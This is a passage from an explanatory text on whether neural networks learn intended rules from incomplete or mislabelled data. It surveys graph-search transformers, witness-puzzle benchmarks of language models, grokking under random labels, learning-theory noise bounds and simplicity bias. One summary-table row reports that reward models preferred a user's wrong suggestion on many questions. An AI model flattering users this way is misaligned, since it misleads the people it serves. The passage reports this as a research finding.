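Other researchers have trained networks to carry out several steps internally. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes experiments with small transformers, the same type of network as BERT, on maps of up to 41 points joined by one-way connections. The network had to name the next point on a route from a given start to a given goal. This is the same as finding the next step of a proof in which every if-then rule has one condition, so the task is simpler than SimpleLogic.

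The researchers trained separate networks on 883 million examples each. A network trained on randomly generated maps, where the goal is usually only one or two steps away, did badly when it had to look further ahead. The researchers trained another on maps they had designed so that all distances were equally common and simple shortcuts did not lead to the right answer. This network was almost perfect on both kinds of map. Since both networks had the same amount of training data, the difference came from the design of the maps.

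The researchers also changed individual attention weights in the successful network and measured how the output responded. They found that the network computes, for each point, the set of points that can be reached from it. Each layer merges these sets, which can double their size. This method accounted for the network's answers on almost all the examples they analysed, which is stronger evidence of a sound rationale than a test score.

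However, a network trained on distances of up to 12 steps could handle distances only up to 14. Fewer training runs succeeded as the maps grew, and neither larger networks nor writing out intermediate steps solved this problem. These experiments show that transformers need not fail the way BERT did on SimpleLogic, but avoiding that failure took a carefully designed training set and vastly more examples.

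Work from 2026 supports the view that training data matters. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a two-layer transformer can learn a complete search procedure, including backing out of dead ends, and apply it to new maps. The proof assumes idealised training and specially constructed step-by-step examples. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), networks rewarded only for the final answer learned to follow a chain link by link and solved harder problems than those in training, provided the training data gave some weight to simple problems. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies if-then rules like those in SimpleLogic and reports better results on differently distributed problems after the researchers reduced the biases that encourage shortcuts and changed the network's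 attention and training objective.

### Puzzles about lying witnesses

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, tested seven large general-purpose language models on logic puzzles about witnesses. The models were not trained on these puzzles, so the results show whether a model applies a stated rule consistently when its wording and structure vary, but not what a classifier learns from a given dataset.

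The rule is to believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says Alice is lying, we should not believe the train is late. If Charlie then says Bob is lying, Alice becomes credible again. New testimony can reverse the answer in either direction, whereas in SimpleLogic extra information can only change a no to a yes.

In the simplest puzzles, each witness accuses the previous one, and the answer is yes when the number of witnesses is odd. In branched puzzles, several chains of witnesses lead to the first one, and the answer is yes only if every chain has an even length. Steging and colleagues generated 2,500 simple puzzles with up to 25 witnesses and 2,540 branched ones with up to 15. They also tested the branched puzzles with the statements in random order. The table shows the MCC of six models.

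| Model | Simple chains | Branched | Branched, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.42 | 21.08 | 21.46 |
| GPT-4o | 47.52 | 24.21 | 32.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.70 | 13.63 | 19.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.91 | 17.09 | 17.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.53 | 9.93 | 6.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.59 | 48.73 | 32.25 |

The models' answers tended to follow the first witness's statement. On simple chains, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time when the answer was yes but only about half the time when it was no. In one branched puzzle, Bob and Charlie both accused Alice, and Dan accused Charlie. GPT-4o followed the chain from Dan to Alice, left out Bob's accusation, and wrongly concluded that the train was late. It got the puzzle right when the statements came in the opposite order. Models also gave different answers to puzzles that differed only in names and statements, although Steging and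 colleagues did not check how much of this was random variation between runs.

The seventh model, o1-preview, which OpenAI had presented as a reasoning model, solved all 75 of the simple puzzles it received. Its explanations sometimes mentioned the pattern of odd and even numbers. Counting witnesses always works for simple chains, so a model can get a perfect score on them without tracing who accused whom. The shortcut fails if Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice, because there are three witnesses but the answer is no.

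To save money, Steging and colleagues tested o1-preview on only 262 branched puzzles, all of which GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. It answered 91.6% correctly. The published precision and recall appear to be swapped, but together with the text they imply that the correct answer was yes for only 12 puzzles, and that in all 22 errors o1-preview answered yes when it should have answered no. A program that always answered no would have scored 95.4%. Still, o1-preview's MCC of 56.73 shows that it was doing more than guessing the more common answer.

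Newer models have since replaced all seven, and Steging and colleagues expected that later ones might solve these puzzles. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test of 1,440 problems about arguments that attack and defend one another, mostly in symbolic notation. In some, the model has to work out which claims stand, and in others it has to add an argument that changes the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 34.5% of the problems completely, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4%. Its success rate still fell from 88.1% on the five simplest levels of structure to 76.5% on the five richest. The comparison did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

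Deveci and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on freshly generated problems of this kind, with a program checking its answers. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. On the three richest levels, none of which appeared in training, it rose from 6.2% to 38.4%, so some of what the model learned carried over to more complex problems. The gains were much larger for constructing arguments (56 percentage points) than for analysing them (10 points). On one type of problem the model learned nothing, even though the program could generate unlimited examples. It produced a correct answer only once in 2,480 training attempts, so there was almost nothing to reward.

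## Modular arithmetic learned from wrong labels

BERT failed to learn a logic rule from hundreds of thousands of correctly labelled problems, but much smaller networks can learn the exact rule in modular arithmetic from a few thousand cases, even when most of the labels are wrong. These experiments are the strongest evidence that a network can find a rule in incomplete and inconsistent data. They also show that a network can have learned a rule and still give wrong answers.

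### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, then 60 + 70 is 17, because the count returns to 0 after 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs to add, counting 60 + 70 and 70 + 60 separately. The answer is one of 113 classes, so random guessing is right 0.9% of the time.

The input encoding does not show that the values are numbers. Each of the two numbers has 113 inputs, one for each possible value, and exactly two of the 226 inputs are switched on in each example. An untrained network therefore has no information that 60 is closer to 61 than to 5.

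All 113 answers remain equally likely until both numbers are known, so the task has no equivalent of the rule counts that helped BERT guess. A network can still memorise the training cases, but that does not help with unseen ones. Accuracy on unseen cases is therefore a much better test of whether a network has learned the rule here than in the legal domains.

### Correct answers long after memorisation

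Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind with some cells missing. In their best-known example, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of all cases. It got nearly every training case right within 1,000 steps. On the other half it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it approached full accuracy only near step 1,000,000. The researchers called this late jump "grokking". If they had stopped training at step 10,000, the network would have seemed able only to memorise.

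Networks trained on less data still reached full accuracy, within limits, but took longer. Power and colleagues trained networks on about 25% to 30% of the cases in a task about rearranging five objects. In that range, removing one percentage point of the data increased the typical time to reach full accuracy by 40% to 50%. With weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each step, the networks needed less than half as much data as with most other adjustments.

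The networks also learned a two-branch rule that divides if the second number is odd and subtracts if it is even. But they never learned the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the cases.

### Networks that contradict their training labels

All the labels in those experiments were correct. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of the 9,409 sums modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. The outcome depended on how strong the weight decay was.

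| Weight decay | Training labels matched | Unseen cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all | nearly all |
| 5 | 70% to 90% | nearly all |
| 15 | about 65% | nearly all |
| 20 | about 1% | about 1% |

Without weight decay, the network memorised the wrong labels but still applied the rule to unseen cases. With a weight decay of 15, it gave the true sum even for mislabelled training cases, so its training accuracy, measured against the given labels, was only 65%. With a weight decay of 20, it learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero. When there were too few training cases or too many errors, networks memorised the training set and did no better than chance on unseen cases.

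The network that had learned both the rule and the errors relied mainly on different neurons for each. In some neurons the weights followed a regular wave, while in others they had no visible pattern. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least regular, the network lost the memorised errors but stayed accurate on unseen cases. When they started with the most regular, it lost the rule and kept the errors.

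Two other common training techniques, dropout and batch normalisation, had similar effects. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Several neurons usually carry the same wave, so this disrupts the rule less than it disrupts a memorised case. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's output, and here it weakened the output of the irregular neurons without removing them. In transformers and deeper networks, however, only weight decay made the networks ignore the wrong labels altogether.

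The success without weight decay depends on the set-up. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 80% of the sums modulo 113 and randomised 10% of the training labels. Without weight decay, the network matched every training label but got none of the unseen cases right. With a little weight decay, it matched nearly all the training labels, both right and wrong, and got nearly all the unseen cases right. Five times as much weight decay made it ignore the wrong labels, and ten times as much prevented it from learning. They used a different training loss, and Doshi and colleagues had also found that networks trained with that loss need much more regularisation.

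### Half of the cases and up to 80% wrong labels

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested much higher error rates. They used half of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They replaced up to 80% of the training labels with wrong answers chosen at random. At 80%, about 5,107 of the 6,384 training labels were wrong and 1,277 were right. The validation and test labels were all correct.

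They trained networks with one hidden layer of between 17 and 4,097 neurons for 200,000 steps, using every training case at each step. Networks too small to memorise all the errors often gave the true sum even for wrongly labelled cases. Accuracy on unseen cases fell as networks approached the size needed to fit every label, then rose again in larger networks, a pattern called double descent. Above that size, larger networks did at least as well as smaller ones, though with some types of neuron accuracy stopped improving early.

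Stronger weight decay moved the turning point to larger networks, because it limits how much a network of a given size can memorise. Size and weight decay therefore have to be chosen together. A large network can learn both the rule and the errors, a small one with strong weight decay may be able to learn only the rule, and one in between can do worse than either.

Liu and Lu also tried networks that use the same weights for both numbers and so always give the same answer to 60 + 70 and 70 + 60. Random errors break this symmetry, so these networks could not memorise them all. Accuracy did not improve steadily with network size, but strong weight decay stopped the networks from fitting the errors and let them recover the rule.

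### Why wrong labels came first

Liu and Lu found that, at the start of training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose earlier than accuracy on the right ones, although one might expect a network to learn the regular cases before the exceptions. This happened in small and large networks and with several training methods. The gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong.

Wang and colleagues explain this by counting cases that share both a number and a label. Such cases push some of the same weights in the same direction, so the network fits them sooner. In a table of correct sums, with the first number down the side and the second along the top, each answer appears exactly once in every row and column, so correctly labelled cases in the same row or column never match. A random label matches about two others in its row and column combined. In a full table with 10% random labels, a correctly labelled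 case has only about 0.2 matches on average. With 80% it has about 1.6, which fits the narrower gap.

Liu and Lu suggest that the effect is more general, because they also saw it with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 5% wrong labels, a network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones after its first training step. But chance could produce these figures even if the network hadn't learned any wrong labels. If a network names the true digit 2.86% of the time and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, it will match 97.14/9, or 10.8%, of them. After the second step, it matched 46.29% of the right labels, and the same calculation gives 6.0% for the wrong ones, close to the reported 6.47%.

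The arithmetic results therefore support the early lead of wrong labels well, but the MNIST result adds little. Liu and Lu limit the effect to the first steps of training on all cases at once. With small batches, each step involves different wrong labels, and the effect may disappear.

### How the rule survives 80% noise

When 80% of the labels are wrong at random, a label is right with a probability of 20%. The remaining 80% is spread over 112 wrong answers, so each of them has a probability of

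$$
\frac{0.8}{112} \approx 0.0071
$$

or 0.71%. The right answer is 28 times as likely as any particular wrong one, although a wrong answer of some kind is four times as likely as the right one. With only two possible answers, 80% wrong labels would instead teach a network the opposite of the rule.

Each sum appears only once in the training set, and four times out of five its label is wrong, so the network has to pool evidence across different sums. If 60 + 70 appeared a thousand times, the network could learn the answer from the most frequent label.

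No single label reliably identifies the right rule, but the training set as a whole overwhelmingly favours it. The rule "a + b" agrees with 1,277 training labels. A rival such as "a + b + 1" agrees only where a random error happens to match it, which is about 46 labels (5,107/112). The same holds for every other fixed shift.

Training adds up the effects of all cases on each weight rather than counting how many cases fit each rule. Wang and colleagues derived that early in training, while the weights are still small, a share α of random labels reduces the combined push towards the rule to (1 − α) times its strength with clean labels, because the random errors contribute zero on average. At 80% noise, a fifth of the push remains. The remaining random variation matters relatively less as the table grows.

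With weight decay, each neuron then shrinks unless the training cases push it to grow faster than the decay reduces it. In the experiment with 10% random labels, most neurons shrank to almost nothing, while a few with regular waves grew. Nearly all of the push behind that growth came from correctly labelled cases.

### How waves add two numbers

Every hidden neuron has 113 weights for the first number, 113 for the second number and 113 for the answer, one for each possible value. In a network that has learned the rule, each of these sets forms a wave when plotted in order from 0 to 112. The frequency ω is the number of full cycles between 0 and 113, and the phase φ is the point in the cycle where the wave starts.

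Waves suit this task because they turn numbers into angles. Angles start again after a full circle, just as the sums start again at 113. If *c* is a possible answer, the three angles for a neuron are

$$
A = \frac{2\pi\omega a}{113} + \varphi_a, \qquad
B = \frac{2\pi\omega b}{113} + \varphi_b, \qquad
C = \frac{2\pi\omega c}{113} + \varphi_c
$$

The calculation is simplest for a neuron that squares its input. It adds cos *A* and cos *B*, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by cos *C* to get its contribution to the score for answer *c*. The square contains the product 2 cos *A* cos *B*, which equals cos(*A* + *B*) + cos(*A* − *B*). Multiplying cos(*A* + *B*) by cos *C* produces, among other terms, half of cos(*A* + *B* − *C*). If the phases satisfy

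$$
\varphi_a + \varphi_b = \varphi_c
$$

they cancel in this term, leaving

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\omega(a+b-c)}{113}\right)
$$

This term is largest when *c* is the correct sum, whatever the frequency. The other terms have phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so they largely cancel in a wide network. A single wave scores the correct answer only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers, but which wrong answers come closest depends on which of the 56 possible frequencies the wave has. Adding one cosine of each frequency, without the factor of one half, gives 56 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

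Most of Liu and Lu's networks used a more common type of neuron, ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Nobody has an exact solution for ReLU networks of this kind, but the trained weights closely resembled the exact solution for neurons that square their sums.

### Keeping one wave per neuron

At high noise, the ReLU networks gave many wrong answers to unseen cases. Liu and Lu suspected that the rule was in the weights but that the memorised errors drowned it out, and they separated the two in four steps:

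1. Split a neuron's 113 output weights into waves of different frequencies, using a Fourier transform.
2. Find the strongest of these waves.
3. Keep only that frequency in the output weights and in both sets of input weights.
4. Do the same for every neuron, and test the network with the filtered weights, without any further training.

Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on unseen cases. A second network, made from the discarded parts of the weights, still reproduced most of the wrong labels but contributed little on unseen cases. The two networks' outputs don't add up exactly to the original's, because each neuron's response to a sum of waves differs from the sum of its responses to the individual waves.

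Two further checks support this interpretation. First, the phases of the remaining waves approximately satisfied φ_a + φ_b = φ_c, or φ_a − φ_b = φ_c in networks trained on subtraction, though the match became looser with more noise. Second, the researchers replaced the ReLU neurons of trained networks with squaring ones. The networks then reproduced fewer of the wrong labels, and their accuracy on unseen cases stayed the same or improved.

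In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found an even greater contrast with less data. The networks had 256 ReLU neurons and learned from 30% of the sums modulo 97. Swaroop measured the frequency and phases of the waves in each neuron's weights, then replaced the weights with ideal waves of equal height, square for the inputs and smooth for the outputs. The table gives mean accuracy on unseen cases, in per cent. The last column gives the results of the same replacement in copies of the networks saved as soon as they matched 99% of their training labels.

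| Wrong labels | Trained network | Ideal waves | Ideal waves, early copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98 | 99.92 | 85.20 |
| 10% | 55.18 | 99.45 | 84.04 |
| 20% | 5.23 | 98.47 | 78.03 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 95.82 | 67.60 |

With 30% wrong labels, the trained networks scored below the 1.03% expected from guessing, and the early copies got between 0% and 0.1% right. This is probably because the right answer to an unseen case never appears as a correct label in the same row or column of the table, so a network that favours answers it has seen there will tend not to give the right one.

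Swaroop applied the method to random weights as a control and got accuracy at the level of guessing, so the method does not supply the rule by itself. It does raise accuracy, though, from 37% to 63% with the wave heights and biases that the early copies had learned to roughly 68% to 85% with ideal waves. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has rather than discovering a new one. The phases are consistent with that, but Swaroop's method did much of the sharpening in this test.

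### A rule in the weights and a rule in use

The original network had nearly everything it needed for modular addition in its weights, but it scored only 0.40% on unseen cases, so its rationale was unsound. Swaroop built a different network from its parts, and that network scored 95.82%.

Doshi and colleagues observed the steps between reproducing wrong labels and correcting them. In the scores for wrongly labelled training cases, two answers stood out, the recorded one and the true sum. Without weight decay, the recorded answer scored higher. With moderate weight decay the two were about level, and with strong weight decay the true sum scored clearly higher. The rule contributed to the output in all three networks, but it determined the answer to these cases only in the last. On unseen cases, which had no memorised answer, the rule determined the answer in all three.

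*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a similar result in small language models trained from scratch on four-digit addition and on questions that combine two relations, with some wrong labels. The models kept the mechanism for working out the right answer even when they gave a memorised wrong one, and the memorisation relied on that mechanism.

Researchers often look for knowledge inside a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the network's internal activity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activity that has no causal link to the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features that mattered most to a probe overlapped only weakly with those that affected the model's output. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output changed the output much more often than removing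 the same number that mattered only to the probe. Elazar and colleagues had proposed in 2021 to remove a property from a network and see whether its behaviour changes, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts.

Filtering by frequency gives stronger evidence than a probe because the remaining weights compute the answers themselves. This shows that the network contains the rule in a usable form, but only tests of the unfiltered network can show whether the rule determines its answers.

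### What made the task favourable

The wrong labels in these experiments were random. If instead 60% of the labels were 1 too high and the rest correct, "a + b + 1" would fit more labels than the true rule. Waves can represent this wrong rule just as easily, with slightly shifted phases, so a network would probably learn it, and filtering would return it with very little noise. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a related result for ordinary addition of long numbers. Models that had already learned to add shorter numbers tolerated up to 80% random labels in further training, but errors in answers the models had generated themselves did more harm than random errors.

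Modular addition is also extremely regular. Changing either number always changes the answer, so every case is evidence about the whole rule, and no part of the rule has to be learned from a few rare cases, as imputability did in tort law. For the same reason, a randomly miscopied number would do no more harm than a random wrong label, unlike the flipped facts in the simulated human rights cases.

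Liu and Lu's training set also covered far more of the possible cases than the one in the welfare benefit experiment. It included half of them, and even at 80% noise, one in ten of all possible cases appeared with its correct label.

Finally, the researchers knew to look for waves. When Liu and Lu instead selected whole neurons using a measure of strength that requires no assumptions about waves, accuracy improved much less than with filtering. They still needed the validation set's correct labels to decide how many neurons to keep. Filtering also worked less well on a transformer. Keeping the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised accuracy on unseen cases from 76.8% to 87.8%, but the transformer still reproduced 36.8% of the wrong labels.

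The waves are harder to see in multiplication. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime is the same task as modular addition with the numbers renamed. The waves don't show when the numbers are in their usual order, and when Liu and Lu selected neurons by how wave-like their weights were, they got no noticeable improvement on multiplication.

A search for the rule can fail even when the network uses it. Swaroop trained networks with tanh neurons instead, on correct labels, and they answered 99.6% of unseen cases correctly. The ideal waves extracted from these networks scored only 0.8%, apparently because their phases follow a slightly different relation from the one the method assumes.

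## Why the cases come out differently

The table gives one typical result from each of the seven cases. The scores use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Case | Defect in the training data | Rule known? | Ordinary test | Test of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefit, 2,400 claims | almost no claims that fail only one condition | yes | 98.97% | 50.05% on distance (accepting everyone scores 50%) |
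| Dutch tort law, 500 cases | about two thirds of the possible cases missing | yes | 98.45% | 91.22% on imputability (always answering yes scores 87.5%) |
| Simulated fair trials, 5,000 cases | none at first, then wrong or unknown facts | yes | MCC 99.49 on clean data, 0 or below with half the facts flipped | MCC 93.09 on the hardest issue, then also 0 or below |
| Coma patients | true outcomes missing for most patients | no | AUC 0.921 to 0.927 | impossible, and ten models rated between 0.6% and 52% of these patients as nearly hopeless |
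| Reward models | people disagree about the better answer | partly | about 70% on a general benchmark | preferred a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of questions |
| Logic problems, depth 6 | none | yes | 95.5% | 57.3% on problems sampled another way |
| Modular addition, strong weight decay | half the cases missing, 35% of labels randomised | yes | about 65% of the recorded labels matched | nearly 100% on unseen cases |

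The amount of damage to the data does not predict whether a network learns the rule. The network trained on logic problems failed although its data had no defects, while the arithmetic network learned the rule from some of the worst data. The arithmetic network's ordinary score understates what it learned, while the other networks' scores overstate what they learned. It lost points when it gave the right answer and the label was wrong, and a test on new cases with the same label errors would give it about the same score.

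### Many functions fit the same cases

A training set determines the answers only for the cases in it. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 cases, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that give each case a yes-or-no answer. The smaller tort law training set probably contained 362 different cases, which leaves 2⁶⁶², or about 10¹⁹⁹, functions that fit it perfectly. One of them is the legal formula. Another differs from it only in the dozen or so unseen cases that fail on imputability alone, where it imposes a duty to pay. Both functions match every training label, so the labels are not evidence for one over the other.

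Several functions can fit the same training data, which philosophers call underdetermination. Training returns only one of them, so the choice must also depend on things such as the network's structure, starting weights and training method. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the same point about large modern networks, in which many settings of the weights can have equally low training error but solve the task in different ways.

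### How many examples are enough

Learning theory has a standard answer for a learner that chooses from a finite list of candidate rules. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give a short proof. The learner draws *m* correctly labelled examples at random and returns any candidate that agrees with all of them. One of the candidates must be the true rule. The number of examples that suffices is

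$$
m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}
$$

Here *H* is the list of candidate rules and |*H*| is its length. The tolerance ε is the highest error rate we accept on new cases from the same source, and δ is the risk we accept that an unlucky sample leads to a rule with an error rate above ε.

To prove it, we start with a candidate whose error rate is above ε. The probability that it agrees with one random example is below 1 − ε, and the probability that it agrees with all *m* examples is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The list contains fewer than |*H*| such candidates, so the probability that any of them agrees with all *m* examples is below |*H*|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

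Suppose a simplified benefit has 64 yes-or-no facts, and its rule requires some subset of them to be true. There are 2⁶⁴ possible subsets, and the natural logarithm of that number is only 44.4. For an error rate of 1% and a risk of 5%, the learner needs (44.4 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 4,700 examples.

This guarantee covers only the average error on cases like those in training. A rule that omits one condition is wrong only on cases that fail that condition alone. In the original welfare benefit design, claims that fail only on distance made up about 0.044% of the data, so a learner could ignore distance and still have an error rate far below 1%. To rule out that omission, we have to set ε to 0.044%, which raises the bound to about 108,000 examples. In the tailored design, such claims made up a twelfth of the data, so about 570 examples would be enough.

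These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, since the bound allows for the worst case. Still, a set of 2,400 claims from the original design has about a 35% chance of containing no claim that fails only on distance. In that case, a rule without the distance condition fits every label.

The bound is also of little use for a network that could represent almost any function. If the list contains all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions of ten facts, the bound calls for about 71,000 examples for an error rate of 1%, although only 1,024 different cases exist. For networks with continuous weights, theorists replace ln|*H*| with other measures of the network's flexibility, but a small sample is still enough only if something narrows the choice of function beforehand.

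### What random errors cost

Angluin and Laird then let each label be wrong with probability η, independently of the case and of other errors. No candidate may now agree with every label, so the learner picks the one with the fewest disagreements. A candidate that is wrong on a share *d* of all cases disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of

$$
(1-\eta)\,d + \eta\,(1-d) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,d
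$$

The true rule has *d* = 0 and disagrees at the rate η. As long as η is below one half, every other candidate disagrees more often, and the candidates keep their order. But the true rule's lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, and it takes four times as many examples to detect a lead half as large. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, states the resulting bound as

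$$
m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}
$$

The last column of the table shows how much the noise multiplies the number of examples.

| Wrong labels (η) | Remaining lead (1 − 2η) | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

*Noise in Classification* (2020) gives a sharper bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Its ε measures the rate of extra disagreements with the noisy labels, which equals the error rate on clean labels multiplied by 1 − 2η. The bound grows with 1/(1 − 2η) for a fixed ε, but with 1/(1 − 2η)² for a fixed error rate on clean labels.

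The same reasoning applies to modular arithmetic with 80% wrong labels. The errors are spread over 112 wrong answers, so the correct answer leads each wrong one by 1 − 0.8 − 0.8/112, or about 0.19. Wrong labels in 40% of yes-or-no cases would leave about the same lead. The rule can still be learned, but it takes about 27 times as many examples as with clean labels.

### When the wrong rule fits best

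More data can't help if the label errors vary by case so that a wrong rule fits the labels better than the true one. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of case, *a* (10% of the data) and *b* (90%). The correct answer is yes for both, but the label is wrong 60% of the time for *a* and 48% of the time for *b*. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that says yes only to *b* disagrees with 47.2%. Fewer than half of all labels are wrong, yet a learner with unlimited data would choose the second rule and misclassify every *a*.

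The true rule doesn't fit the data best here because more than half of the labels for *a* are wrong. If the error rate stays below one half for every kind of case, the true rule still fits best, even if some kinds have many more errors than others. Theorists call this condition Massart noise. Diochnos notes that it can represent human experts who find some cases harder to label.

The average error rate is therefore the wrong measure. The evidence for a condition comes from its decisive cases, and a few errors in them can cancel it. A theorem by Kearns and Li, which Diochnos explains, limits how much error a learning method can tolerate when an adversary replaces a share of the training examples with any cases and labels he likes. If that share is ε/(1 + ε) or more, no method can guarantee an error rate below ε in every domain. For a 1% error rate, the limit is just under 1% of the examples.

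The proof uses two rules that are identical except that the second has one extra condition. The rules disagree only on cases that fail this condition but meet all the others. Suppose these make up 1% of all cases. The adversary adds just enough of them with the opposite label to make both labels equally common among them. The training data then look the same whichever rule is true.

Several of the real and simulated datasets have errors of this kind without any adversary. Examples are the recorded deaths of asthma patients, preference labels on pairs where most annotators choose a longer answer over an accurate one, and the fair trial records with flipped facts. Angluin and Laird warn that their result may not apply when errors change the facts instead of the label.

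They also mention a 1986 experiment in which Quinlan found that wrong labels generally did more harm than wrong facts. That seems to conflict with the harm that flipped facts did in the fair trial domain. However, Quinlan varied the noise in each fact separately, while Steging and colleagues flipped facts throughout the record. No experiment has tested whether this difference in method explains the difference in results.

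### Why training often settles for simple features

Noise cannot explain the results on the logic problems, because their labels were all correct. Researchers have proposed that training has a simplicity bias, meaning that networks tend to use the simplest feature that separates the classes, even if a more complicated one would work as well or better.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. In their theoretical example, one input is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, so a single cut separates them. A second input is 0 for one class and falls on either side of 0 for the other, so separating them takes two cuts. Either input alone is enough for perfect accuracy, and the remaining inputs are noise. They proved that a network with one hidden layer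 learns to rely almost entirely on the first input.

The set-up suggests that this happens because, early in training, the change in an input's weights depends mostly on how that input alone correlates with the label. The single-cut input correlates perfectly, while the two-cut input has zero correlation because the values on either side cancel out. By the time the network could start to combine the pieces, it has already removed the training error using the single-cut input, so little error remains to change the weights.

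The same mechanism could explain why the benefit networks missed the distance condition. But the theorem concerns a different dataset, and nobody has tracked the benefit networks' weights during training to check. The mechanism could also explain the results on the logic problems, since counting if-then rules is simpler than chaining six of them, but no experiment has varied the difficulty of the chaining while keeping the correlation fixed.

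In their best-known experiment, Shah and colleagues trained four kinds of image network on 50,000 pictures, each with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. All four kinds reached 100% accuracy. Randomly swapping the digits lowered their accuracy to chance, but swapping the vehicles had no effect. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

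In another experiment, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the answers, while each of the more complicated features could predict all of them. Fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new cases. When trained without it, they learned the complicated features and scored 100%. So the bias toward simple features can persist even when it lowers accuracy on ordinary test cases.

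Later work suggests that such extreme behaviour depends on the circumstances. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the pictures of digits and vehicles and, by concentrating on the strongest components of what networks learn, finds networks that do use the vehicles. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training methods, standard gradient descent and the newer Muon, on digits with a misleading pixel. Gradient descent tends to learn the dominant feature. When the pixel was faint, that feature was the digit, and gradient descent did better than Muon. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to be the dominant feature.

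*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a very simple case, a linear model with one genuine and one misleading feature. If the features have strengths β_c and β_s, and the misleading one agrees with the label in a share α of the cases, the misleading one dominates when

$$
\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c
$$

The two sides of the condition are the features' average products with the label, which determine the first update to the weights. If the misleading feature agrees with the label in 98% of examples, it dominates when it is more than about 4% stronger than the genuine one. With 75% agreement, it has to be more than twice as strong. The results of a toy experiment matched this condition.

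### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when networks switch to a more complicated feature. They treat learning as writing the shortest possible description of the labels. The description consists of the model itself, which has a fixed length, and the information needed to correct its predictions, which grows with every example. If the complicated model takes *K* more bits to describe and saves *s* bits per example, it becomes the better choice when the number of examples exceeds

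$$
N = \frac{K}{s}
$$

The test used pictures of coloured digits, and networks had to tell small digits from large ones. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue, while the digit's shape was the real one. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In a second version, small watermarks predicted the answer better than shape did, but only in the settings the training pictures came from. With enough data, networks switched from shape to the watermarks. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

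For a condition in a legal rule, *s* depends on how often that condition alone decides a case. If each such case saves the same number of bits, the tailored welfare data would lower the switching point for the distance condition by a factor of about 190. This agrees in direction with the experiment, where tailoring the data helped far more than adding claims of the original kind.

The theory also explains why more data sometimes makes a network's rationale worse, as in the watermark case. But the evidence for it comes from only one family of artificial pictures. It also assumes that each model uses a separate feature, whereas the real networks switched gradually and used both features near the switching point.

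### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

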